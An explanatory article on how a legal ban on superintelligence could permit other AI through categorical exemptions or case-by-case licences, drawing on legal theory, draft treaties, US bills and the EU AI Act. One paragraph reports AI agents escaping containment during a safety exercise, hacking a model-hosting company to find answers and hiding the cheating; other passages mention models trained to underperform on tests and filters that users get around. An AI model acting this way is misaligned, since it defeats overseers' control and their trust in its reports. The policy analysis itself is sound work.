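# Case-by-case licensing and categorical exemptions for AI permitted under a ban on superintelligence

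## What a ban on superintelligence would leave legal

A ban on superintelligence is a law or treaty that forbids anyone to build or run artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than human beings. Most people who propose such bans want to keep other kinds of AI, such as software that reads medical scans or drives cars, so they must also decide which systems stay legal. The law can permit these systems through categorical exemptions or case-by-case licences. A categorical exemption leaves a class of systems legal in advance, with no individual approval. A case-by-case licence permits one named system, training run or developer. A licensing body grants the licence after a review and can later suspend or revoke it.

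The choice between case-by-case licensing and categorical exemptions was still open in late 2026. The signatories of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence want a prohibition that lasts until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support (reprinted in Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, 2026, for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty that leaves small training runs alone, supervises larger ones and forbids the largest. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would ban superintelligence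 and require federal approval before the public release of other advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Senators of both parties were meanwhile negotiating a milder law, but the talks stalled at the end of September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). By early December Congress had three newer proposals. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

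### The systems a ban has to tell apart

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability across almost all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet. Narrow AI handles one task or field, such as looking for tumours in chest scans. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task. A large language model, for example, learns from large amounts of text and can then draft a contract or debug a program without being rebuilt for either task. Most of the legal difficulty concerns general-purpose AI, because a more capable version of it is the most likely route to superintelligence.

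Drafters do not agree on a definition of superintelligence. Hardin gives the definition behind the Statement as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, sets a higher bar in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, describing AI "vastly more capable than humans across every domain". The MIRI treaty by Scher and colleagues defines it by consequences, as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A system slightly better than the best experts at most office work, but incapable of destroying humanity, would therefore count as superintelligence under the Statement's definition but not under MIRI's, though MIRI's limits on training might still cover it.

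Smaller changes of wording can matter just as much. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counted a system as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. A prosecutor could plausibly have applied that definition to general-purpose models already on sale. The bill they introduced about three weeks later sets the threshold at beating human performance in most domains or tasks, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

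Ability is hard to measure in advance, so drafters often use training compute instead. This is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. A threshold is a number, usually of training compute, at which a different legal treatment begins. According to MIRI's *Summary*, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, about what a well-funded university laboratory has, cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and by then developers had trained an estimated 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in a standard number format. Running continuously at that speed, the laboratory's sixteen chips would need about twenty years to reach 10^25 FLOP. They would reach 10^22, the threshold at which supervision begins under MIRI's treaty, in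 about a week.

Compute is only a rough measure of ability, and it becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that trend continues, a level of ability that takes 10^25 FLOP to reach now would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in three years. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven by itself.

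### Why a ban reaches beyond superintelligence itself

If experts could specify exactly which AI systems would be superintelligent, legislators could ban only those, and nobody would need exemptions or licences. Some weapons treaties are nearly this specific. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which Scher and colleagues discuss as a precedent, bans the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and an inspector can often judge a laser's purpose from its design.

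AI developers, by contrast, get a model's abilities from an automated training process rather than writing them in line by line, and they find out what the model can do by testing it after much of the work is over. Scher and colleagues write that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels", and that the field has no reliable way to predict it. They therefore extended their prohibition to activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence. They reason that a limit set too low rules out some useful AI, but people may not discover that a limit is too high until somebody has built the dangerous system.

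A ban with a wide margin covers many systems that nobody fears, so it needs a rule for what stays legal. For example, Scher and colleagues adapted MIRI's definition of AI from a Senate bill on AI whistleblowers, and they concede that it may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. They made it broad because a definition that covered only machine learning might encourage researchers to develop some other technique outside its terms and keep racing.

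### Two systems under each device

One hypothetical system is a medical imaging model that only marks suspected tumours on chest scans. Another is a general research agent, a large language model with access to a web browser, a programming environment and an automated laboratory. Given a question, the agent can read the literature, propose an experiment, run it and decide what to try next.

If the law exempts AI for medical diagnosis, the developer of an imaging model can read the definition, perhaps pay a lawyer for an opinion, and proceed if the model qualifies. Any rules for medical devices still apply, but the ban doesn't require officials to review the model, so they might never do so.

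The developer of the research agent has a harder time with the same kind of law. MIRI's treaty permits narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. A research agent does scientific discovery, but it may not be narrow, because the same agent could both design chemistry experiments and improve AI algorithms. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds systems that can automate AI research. An exemption leaves the developer to judge, at least at first, whether the agent is narrow, even though the developer has a financial interest in the answer.

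Developers can also be wrong about their own agents. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts an incident that Sanders referred to when he announced his bill. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment. They also tried to hide the cheating.

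Under licensing, both developers apply and wait for a decision, and either may be refused. Reviewers would presumably approve the imaging model, but its developer would still have spent time on the application and paid fees, and hospitals would have gone without the tool in the meantime. The research agent's developer has to satisfy the approval test, which is whatever the law requires an applicant to show, for example a proof or a risk below some limit. Reviewers can consider details that a definition written years earlier could not anticipate, such as which tools the agent can reach and how it behaved in trials. They can attach conditions or refuse approval. Roll Call reports that under the Sanders-Casar bill, firms would submit a plan before development and then seek final approval before public deployment.

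The imaging model might still need review under MIRI's treaty. The treaty's research restrictions do not cover medical diagnosis, but a large enough training run would need permission, which the treaty's technical body can grant for specialised medical runs.

### Default and burden of proof

Exemptions and licensing set different defaults for a system that nobody has yet made a decision about. A system in an exempt class is legal unless the state acts to stop it, while a system that needs a license is illegal until the state grants one. If deadlock or a shortage of staff keeps officials from acting, the exempt system can still run and the unlicensed one cannot. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, for example, the pause on advanced AI would start at once and, as Stan reports, end only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. If Congress created the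 department and then failed to fund it, the pause would continue.

Exemptions also need a default for systems that fit no category. If legislators write a closed list of exempt classes, a new kind of AI is illegal until they add it, whereas if they list what is forbidden, it is legal until they prohibit it.

Exemptions and licences also differ in who bears the burden of proof, meaning who has to produce the evidence and who loses when it is inconclusive. Under an exemption, the authorities would normally have to show that a system fell outside the exempt class. Under licensing, the applicant has to show that the system passes, and doubt counts against the applicant. Scher and colleagues add a presumption against developers who skip the process. Unauthorised work that breaks the treaty's training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so the authorities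 don't have to prove what the developer was trying to build.

The legal default and the burden of proof usually go together, but drafters can separate them. Negotiators in the Senate talks debated whether the US commerce secretary should be able to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). They also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). If a model needed no permission until the government used that power, it would be legal by default, but its developer would still have to produce evidence on request.

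For very capable general systems, the burden of proof may decide more cases than the evidence does. Nobody can currently prove that such a system is safe, or that a particular training run is the one that would produce superintelligence, so whichever side has to prove its claim will often lose.

### False approvals and false refusals

Lawmakers will misjudge some systems whether they use categorical exemptions or case-by-case licences. Either can lead to a false approval, which permits a dangerous system, or a false refusal, which blocks or delays a safe one.

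Suppose developers want to release 1,000 systems, of which 10 are dangerous, and reviewers catch nine in ten dangerous systems but wrongly reject one in ten safe ones. If an exemption covers all 1,000, all 10 dangerous systems are released and no safe ones are blocked. If all 1,000 need a licence, one dangerous system gets through, reviewers reject 99 safe ones, and the other 891 safe ones reach their users late. A ban with no exceptions blocks all 10 dangerous systems and all 990 safe ones. But if drafters could write an exemption that covered 900 of the safe systems and none of the dangerous ones, and the rest still needed a licence, wrongful rejections would fall from 99 to 9 and no more dangerous systems would get through than if all 1,000 needed one. The imaging model, unlike the research agent, looks like a candidate for such an exemption.

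People disagree about how much it matters to approve a dangerous system or refuse a safe one. Scher and colleagues think a false approval could end in human extinction. They add that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. Officials can reverse a refusal the following year, though the treaty's drafters accept that they would be giving up useful AI. How much more weight to give a false approval depends on how likely the catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything, while most put the chance lower. Reversing a refusal also comes too late for some people, such as a patient whose tumour the refused AI could have detected.

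A delay could also give rivals time to catch up. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," President Donald Trump said in September, in remarks that Roll Call quoted. On that view, refusing any American system, safe or not, helps China. Scher and colleagues accept part of this argument. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months, which is one reason they wrote a treaty centred on both countries.

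## Deciding in advance or case by case

Legal theorists have long discussed whether the law should settle a question in advance or leave it to whoever handles the case. A rule is a legal norm whose content lawmakers fix before anyone acts, while a standard is one whose content somebody settles when applying it. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) illustrates the difference with the work of a police officer. An officer told to ticket drivers who go faster than 55 miles per hour only has to measure speeds, while one told to "ensure safe driving" also has to decide what safe driving is.

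*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when a law's content is decided, and treats its level of detail as a separate question. A rule can be a single number or a thousand pages of tables, and a standard can be one word or a long list of factors.

A categorical exemption resembles a rule, and a case-by-case licence resembles a decision under a standard, but either can work like the other. An exemption for "narrow AI" that never defines the term leaves whoever applies it to decide which systems are narrow, while a statute could require a licensing body to approve any system that passes a fixed test. Licensing also differs from a standard such as negligence, under which a court judges conduct after the fact. A licence applicant gets a decision before acting, so the developer has to wait but doesn't have to guess how a court will rule.

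### Where a category fits badly

Schauer's article, which summarises the theory in his book *Playing by the Rules*, describes a rule as an entrenched generalisation. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, stands in for the aim that only responsible people should drive. The age limit is over-inclusive because it keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road, and under-inclusive because it lets some reckless adults drive. Officials entrench the generalisation when they follow it even where it defeats its purpose. If they let every responsible fifteen-year-old drive, the age limit would be only a rule of thumb, and they would be practising what Schauer calls particularistic decision-making. According to DeCew's review of the book, Schauer thinks over- and under-inclusion raise the question of whether to keep or revise a rule, but do not make it defective.

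An over-inclusive exemption falsely approves a dangerous system, while an under-inclusive one leaves out a safe system, whose developer is then refused or at least has to apply unnecessarily. Officials may find the false approval harder to correct on the spot. Schauer observes that, under a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule, admitting a well-behaved guide dog seems to take less authority than stretching the rule to keep out bears and pigs. Removing a dangerous system from an exemption is more like keeping out the bear, because officials would be forbidding something that the text allowed, and a developer who had relied on the text might well sue.

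Diver shows why it is hard to avoid these errors with better wording in his 1983 article, *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*. He wants the words of a legal text to have a settled meaning for its readers (transparency), the text to be easy to apply (accessibility), and its results to match the policy behind it (congruence). He then drafts a retirement rule for airline pilots in three ways. "No flying after sixty" is clear but grounds healthy pilots. "No flying if you pose an unreasonable risk" is close to the real aim, but people will read it differently. A set of tables covering factors such as age, experience, blood pressure and eyesight might sort pilots accurately but would be hard to use. An AI exemption could take the same three forms, as a compute limit, a phrase like "no unreasonable risk", or a long table of abilities, tools and safeguards.

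Adding exceptions does not remove the difficulty. If the law lets especially robust sixty-year-olds fly planes, somebody has to define "robust". Diver considers "reasonably healthy", which is vague, and "able to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes", which is clear but has little to do with flying.

### The price of writing a rule and of applying a standard

In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, Ehrlich and Posner (1974) analyzed the costs and benefits of making laws precise. Diver adapted their classification into four headings: how far people comply, how often the text gives the wrong result, what it costs to write, and what it costs to apply. Kaplow's analysis depends mostly on the last two. Rules typically cost more to create, because lawmakers have to work out the answers beforehand. Standards cost more to use, because each person deciding how to act and each official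 who later applies the standard has to work out what it requires.

Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper therefore depends on the number of cases. Suppose a rule that says which AI systems are exempt costs $10 million to research and write, and then $1,000 per system to apply. A standard costs $1 million to write, but each system needs a $100,000 review, counting the time of both applicant and reviewers. For ten systems, the rule costs about $10 million in total and the standard $2 million. For 1,000 systems, the rule costs $11 million and the standard $101 million. The rule costs $9 million more to write but saves $99,000 per system, so it becomes cheaper at about 91 systems.

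Part of the work of writing a rule is getting people to agree on it. Diver expects legislatures and commissions with many members to prefer vague wording because it lets them avoid settling their disagreements, especially if fewer people will fill in the details later. A treaty on superintelligence would have many parties with differing interests, so its negotiators would be tempted to permit "safe" or "narrow" AI and leave a technical committee to define those terms. That would make the negotiations cheaper and give the committee much of the power to decide what the ban covers.

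The break-even point does not account for wrong decisions. Diver's example of bank charters shows why they matter. In the 1970s the US Comptroller of the Currency received about 120 formal applications a year to open national banks, and judged them on factors such as the bank's earning prospects and the needs of the community. On the illustrative figures above, a precise rule would have reached the break-even point within a year. Diver still defended the vague criteria, because whether a new bank would fail, or drag down an existing one, depended on many local conditions, and he thought simple rules would often get it wrong.

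### Adding the cost of error

If a false approval could cost $1 trillion, cutting the probability of that loss by one in ten million is worth $100,000 on average. Reviewing a system costs $99,000 more than checking it against a written rule, so a review that achieves this reduction repays its extra cost. On these figures, licensing looks worthwhile even for thousands of systems.

The result depends on the review reducing the risk, and a review cannot remove more risk than the system poses. If the chest-scan model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing such a catastrophe, even a perfect review is worth only $1,000. If the research agent has a one-in-10,000 chance, reviewers who caught one dangerous agent in a hundred would cut the probability by one in a million, which is worth $1 million. Whether a review is worth its cost therefore depends on how risky the system is as well as how good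 the reviewers are.

Nobody knows these probabilities, and a licensing body could not learn them from its own record. At 1,000 reviews a year, it would take 10,000 years to review ten million systems. Secretly giving reviewers some models with planted dangerous behaviour and counting how many they catch would measure the reviewers' skill, but not how common dangerous systems are. Reviews might increase the risk if developers did less testing of their own because they expected the licensing body to find any problems.

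The calculation also has to include false refusals. Suppose a safe system would be worth $100 million to its developer and users, and reviewers wrongly refuse one safe system in ten. Each application for a safe system then carries an expected loss of $10 million, a hundred times the price of the review. The review is then worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by at least about one in 100,000. If delays in approval cost users of a safe system another $10 million, the required cut roughly doubles.

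Someone worried about extinction could reply that $1 trillion is far too low. Eight billion lives at $1 million each would make the loss $8 quadrillion, and the review would then need to cut the probability by only about one in 800 million, even counting wrongful refusals. But with a loss that large, almost any review that lowers the probability at all would pass the test, so the calculation no longer helps distinguish good licensing systems from bad ones.

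Large potential losses can also favour refusing a system without review. Among the 1,000 systems imagined earlier, reviewers approved 891 safe ones and one dangerous one, so an approved system had about a one-in-900 chance of being dangerous. Even if a dangerous system caused a loss of only $1 trillion, the expected loss from approving a system would be over $1 billion, against a benefit of $100 million. So the argument from catastrophic error supports licensing only for systems risky enough to be worth reviewing, and only if reviewers are accurate enough that approving a system is worth the remaining risk.

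### Notice, evasion and learning

Kaplow's second main point is that people are more likely to act as lawmakers intended if they can find out cheaply how a rule applies to what they are planning. The developer of an imaging model, for instance, could leave out any feature that would take the product outside a clear exemption. A vague standard would give the developer much less guidance at the design stage.

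Diver thinks this matters less for licences. He argues that a licensing test mainly helps officials predict how an applicant will behave, so drafters can make it vaguer than a prohibition. This seems less true of AI. A developer may commit money and staff long before applying, and has to choose which safety research to do in the meantime. If the approval test does not say what evidence counts, some developers will do the wrong research and others will never apply. Diver concedes a similar point about banks, where more precise criteria might have attracted applicants who were put off by the cost of compiling the economic data.

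A clear rule is also easier to enforce, which in Diver's view discourages attempts to evade it. But developers also know exactly how far they can go. A company could market a general research agent as a chemistry tool, or divide a project into parts that each qualify for an exemption. Under a standard, officials can ask what the product actually does, but they still depend on the applicant for much of the answer. Under licensing, some of the evasion therefore happens in the application instead of in the product's design.

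Officials can learn things from licensing that the legislature didn't know when it passed the ban. After reviewing thirty research agents, for example, they might notice that the dangerous ones all had access to the code of other AI models, and could then write an exemption for agents without that access. If exempt developers don't have to report anything to the state, officials learn about their systems mainly from the news. Requiring these developers to register would partly fix this and take much less work than licensing them.

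Bank chartering shows that officials can also decide many applications without producing anything others can learn from. According to Diver, successive Comptrollers gave little or no explanation for their decisions, so almost no body of precedent developed. They approved 18% of applications in 1965, 66% in 1973, 45% in 1977 and 88% in 1980. Banking conditions and policy both changed in those years, so the swings do not prove that the decisions were arbitrary, but applicants had little way of telling whether they were. In 1980 the staff of the Senate Banking Committee pointed to frequent disagreement among the Comptroller's reviewers and said the vague standards had exposed the process to charges of favouritism. To learn from its cases, an AI licensing body would have to write down its reasons and, as far as security allowed, publish them.

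### What changes when the law is a ban on superintelligence

Lawmakers usually expect to learn from their mistakes. Diver assumes that a rulemaker who discovers a bad fit can amend the rule, though amending it is costly and the rule does some damage in the meantime. Courts can likewise develop a standard of care from one accident to the next. With superintelligence, the first serious false approval might be impossible to undo, so a ban cannot rely on courts to define a norm after the harm. Exemptions and licences both avoid this problem because somebody decides before the system runs.

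The risk of irreversible error may not be enough to justify individual review. Diver expects lawmakers to choose flexible or intricate formulas when misclassification would do great harm, and cites the US Supreme Court's objection to rigid death penalty statutes, which he attributes to the gravity of executing someone in error. But he thought a crude rule worth keeping for pilots, who had to retire at sixty, even though the stakes there were also high. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted that limit in 1959 while admitting that the data did not show any particular age at which flying became hazardous. After years of opposition from the pilots' union, Congress ordered a medical study. The panel examined a wide range of medical tests and performance simulations and found none that predicted a pilot's decline accurately enough to replace age.

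The pilots' case is probably the better guide to the most capable AI. Individual review improves on a crude category only if reviewers can tell dangerous systems from safe ones. If they cannot, a licensing body will spend more money to make about as many mistakes, and a crude limit with a wide safety margin may be the better choice. Individual review becomes easier to justify as tests of AI systems improve.

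Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any time, comes from a few companies. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this makes it relatively easy for the state to oversee without a huge increase in staff. Narrow AI comes from a far larger number of hospitals, manufacturers, universities and small firms. On the figures used earlier, a rule becomes cheaper than case-by-case review at 91 cases. A few dozen frontier models fall below that number, while narrow systems would quickly exceed it. Both cost and risk therefore favour exempting narrow systems and reviewing frontier ones.

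The number of licensing reviews may grow quickly. Ball warns that frontier AI is advancing so fast that a threshold set today will later cover many more models, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. If 30 models exceeded a threshold this year and the number tripled annually, there would be 270 in two years. He adds that developers already update their models almost weekly. If ten companies each needed a new licence for every weekly update, the licensing body would receive 520 applications a year. At $100,000 per review, that would cost $52 million.

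Ball proposes regulating the company instead of the model, so that oversight covers all its models, its internal processes and its approach to security. A ban could borrow this idea by licensing developers and letting them make minor updates without new approval, which would greatly reduce the number of cases. But a careful company can still build a dangerous model, so major new models would still need their own review. The idea also assumes that officials know which companies to watch. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects many more companies to produce frontier models if progress stops depending on enormous training runs.

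Caputo, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, worries mainly that laws will go out of date. Many AI laws and drafts assume that models become more capable through pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. By early 2025 developers were also improving models by having them reason at length when answering a question, and a limit on training compute does not obviously count that reasoning. Caputo adds that legal terms can become outdated too. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose "models", although the risk may increasingly come from "systems" and "agents" that combine a model with tools. Ball likewise objects that many existing thresholds would have missed reasoning models that were plainly at the frontier.

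Caputo also reported growing evidence that pretraining was reaching its limits, though some researchers disputed this. The legal argument holds even if they were right, as long as there is a second route to greater ability that the text fails to count. Caputo concludes that rules have to be specific to mean anything, but that "overspecification can prove a trap" as technology changes. Under a ban, an outdated exemption is worse than an outdated licensing requirement, because it lets dangerous systems through and the developers who benefit have good reason to keep quiet. When an outdated requirement catches harmless systems, their developers will complain until somebody changes it.

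### Rules that can give way

Schauer presents rule-based and particularistic decisions as points on a continuum, and most workable laws lie between the ends. He thinks familiar legal systems give many rules presumptive force, which means officials normally follow a rule but can depart from it for a strong enough reason.

An exemption could work the same way. A ban might exempt medical imaging but provide that the exemption lapses in extraordinary circumstances, for instance if a system turns out to be able to improve AI algorithms, or if the licensing body finds evidence of an imminent catastrophe. Developers of ordinary imaging software could rely on the exemption, and officials could still respond to cases its drafters hadn't foreseen. The blocking power that US senators discussed in 2026 could have a similar effect.

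The exemption gives developers security only if "extraordinary" means that the reason for lifting it must be much stronger than the reason for refusing an ordinary licence. If officials can lift it whenever they think that best overall, they are practising what Schauer calls rule-sensitive particularism. They would give some weight to the value of having a rule, but developers would have to predict their judgment in every case. The law could require evidence that a system has a named ability, or let any suspension of the exemption expire after a few weeks unless a court extends it.

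A clause that makes an exemption lapse is useful only if officials learn of problems in time. They would need reports of incidents and unexpected abilities from developers who otherwise never have to contact them. They would also need a way to stop a system already in use. Ball stresses that AI systems are software, which people can copy without limit. Withdrawing permission does not delete the copies, so an exemption that lapses works better for systems on a few known servers than for those that anyone can download.

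As Caputo describes it, the EU's AI Act instead presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A model below that threshold also qualifies if evaluations show "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that it has them. The Commission must keep the criteria up to date, which partly addresses the problem of rules becoming outdated.

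In practice, one half of a hybrid can displace the other. Caputo expects the EU's number to be more decisive than the word "presumption" suggests, because the AI Office has limited staff and the number gives it a definite place to draw the line. Similarly, US law allowed the FAA to exempt individual pilots from the age limit, but by the time Diver wrote, the agency had refused every petition without a hearing, and the courts had upheld it each time. Granting exemptions more freely would have had a drawback too, since Diver points out that handling such petitions takes many of the same resources as judging every pilot individually. With an exemption that can lapse, case-by-case review could instead displace the exemption. If officials suspended it every few months, cautious developers would start asking for permission before they built anything, and the licensing body would have to review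 imaging software again.

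## Writing an exempt category into law

To exempt a class of AI systems, lawmakers have to describe it well enough for developers and inspectors to agree on what belongs in it. They can define the class by the field people use the systems in, the purpose the makers state, what the systems can do in tests, how general and autonomous the systems are, or how developers trained them. They can also let an authority decide which systems are exempt and keep a list of them. Recent laws and drafts include examples of most of these approaches, though many of the exemptions are from duties far lighter than a ban.

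The exemptions a law needs depend on how it defines AI. Scher and colleagues define it broadly, as any computer system whose work involves thinking, planning, learning or acting, whether in the physical world, in society or online. A thermostat that learns a household's habits arguably fits this definition. The breadth does little harm in their treaty because the main duties apply to large training runs, clusters of AI chips and certain kinds of research, so a thermostat maker has almost nothing to comply with. A statute that used the same definition to ban AI and then listed exceptions would be much riskier, because anything the drafters forgot to list would be illegal.

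### Field of use

Article IV(4) of MIRI's treaty would let the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the treaty day to day, grant carve-outs for "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology" and whatever else its Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can allow a supervised training run above the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, or give runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP a presumption of approval. Some specialised models are already trained at this scale. EvolutionaryScale, a biotechnology company, used slightly more than 10^24 FLOP to train ESM3, a protein model it announced in 2024.

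Most people can tell whether a product belongs to a field, so defining an exemption by field works for the chest-scan model. But the field only describes where people use a system, not what else it can do. A hospital assistant built on the strongest general model available is also medical technology. Someone who wanted to train a general model past the ceiling could use textbooks and patient records, add the mathematics, programming and ordinary English that a medical assistant might plausibly need, and apply under the medical category.

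Scher and colleagues partly guard against this in Article VIII, which permits research on specific applications only if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Reviewers would often struggle to apply that condition in advance. For example, the transformer began as a method for machine translation, which would have looked like a specific application in 2017.

### The purpose a maker states

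The EU's AI Act relies mainly on intended purpose. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, such as employment, law enforcement and border control, and makers of AI for those uses take on extra duties. Article 6(3) then lets some of these systems off. In the text as amended in July 2026, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, a listed system escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets any one of four conditions:

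- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews the result;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies. The same amendments postponed many of the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so few makers have had to rely on the exemption yet.

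The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) show how fine the legal distinctions have to be. A program that scans visa applications, sorts the papers into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates can use the exemption, but not if it also labels papers as "useful" or "less useful". Showing a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions counts as preparatory work, but recommending an outcome for the case does not. The Commission reads the conditions narrowly but adds no separate test of risk, so a system that meets one of them may qualify "despite the fact that certain risks might remain".

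An obvious way to evade such a law is to write a modest purpose into the product's documents, which the draft guidelines are meant to prevent. The law firm Gowling WLG interprets them to mean that makers cannot escape the high-risk class with disclaimers or narrow descriptions. Another firm, William Fry, warns that contractual carve-outs "without coherent operational substance" will not protect a provider either. Just adding a human reviewer doesn't help. If several AI systems, including agents that work together, jointly have a material influence on a decision about an individual, the European Commission treats them as one system. A superintelligence ban would need a similar provision, because a developer could otherwise split a research agent into a literature reader, an experiment planner and a laboratory controller, and claim an exemption for each.

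These safeguards work against makers who misdescribe their products. They are much less effective when a maker describes a product's purpose honestly but the product can do far more, as with a research agent sold to chemists.

The 2026 amendments contain a better model, a new prohibition on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. It covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers any system whose design, training or capabilities make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, unless the maker has adequate safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that makers remain free to develop image generation in general. An exemption from a superintelligence ban could use the same structure, covering chemistry software unless its use for AI research was reasonably foreseeable,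 with or without modest changes to the software.

### Software that a professional can check

US law exempts some medical software if a professional can check its advice. Under section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, clinical decision software is not a medical device, and so needs no clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment, must display or analyse medical information, must support or advise a health professional, and must let that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations so that they need not rely primarily on it.

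The chest-scan model, which seemed the easiest case for an exemption from a superintelligence ban, fails the first condition of the health exemption. Congress left it under FDA review because medical device law addresses missed tumours rather than AI that escapes control. A general language model that advises doctors and cites its evidence has a better chance of qualifying. If drafters copied the health exemption into a ban, they would therefore reverse the right result in some of the clearest cases.

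The size of this category has also depended on how the FDA interprets the statute. In 2022 guidance, the agency generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a set of options. In January 2026, with the statute unchanged, the FDA said it would not enforce device rules where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency can also bring a type of exempt software back under device law, by formal order after public comment, if it finds that type reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

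A similar condition in a ban might exempt AI whose users can check its work. That seems sensible for a model that proposes a mathematical proof, which a computer can verify. The condition would be a weaker safeguard for advice that only an expert could assess, and weaker still if the system were more capable than the expert. Developers could formally meet the condition by having the model write a persuasive explanation, even if it didn't describe how the model reached its answer.

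### What a system is able to do

*The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act*, a 2026 bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. It would exempt some software based on what the software can do. Its definition of a chatbot leaves out software whose responses are "limited to contextualized replies" and which is "unable to respond on a range of topics outside of a narrow specified purpose". A shop's assistant that can discuss only orders and returns would therefore be exempt.

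The scope of the exemption depends on what "unable" means. Many narrow assistants are general language models with an instruction or filter that keeps them on topic, and users can often get around it. Scher and colleagues note that it is relatively easy to craft inputs that make today's leading models produce what their developers tried to prevent. If "unable" means that no prompt can get the software off its subject, few products built on a large language model will qualify. If it means unable in ordinary use, a developer can qualify by adding a filter. The second reading may be good enough for a law about harm to users, but under a ban it would exempt even the most capable model in the world if the company running it added a filter.

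Lawmakers could instead use test results and exempt any model that scores below a set level on a test such as a collection of AI research tasks. Scher and colleagues would have preferred limits based on capability, but developers cannot test a model before they have trained it. A developer therefore could not use a capability exemption to decide whether it was safe to start a training run, though the exemption could clear a finished model for release. Even then, a developer could train the model to do badly on the listed tests, or submit it without the tools that customers will later connect to it.

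The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its maker places it on the market. The definition sets no minimum number of tasks. It also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That exclusion is reasonable in a law about products, but a ban that copied it would exempt a superintelligence for as long as its developer kept it in the laboratory.

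### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a test based on a system's autonomy (how far it can act without direction), generality (the breadth of what it can do), and intelligence (how well it does it). He sees the greatest danger in systems that are strong in all three, and bases the tiers of his proposed regime on how many of them a system combines. Used as an exemption, the test would leave a system legal if it were clearly weak in at least one.

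A program that predicts protein structures may outperform every biologist, but it is neither general nor autonomous. A self-driving car is capable and autonomous, but only on roads. A language model that answers questions and then stops is general and capable but has little autonomy. The research agent has all three properties and would not be exempt. Developers could also make a product legal under the test by changing its design, for example by restricting the agent to chemistry.

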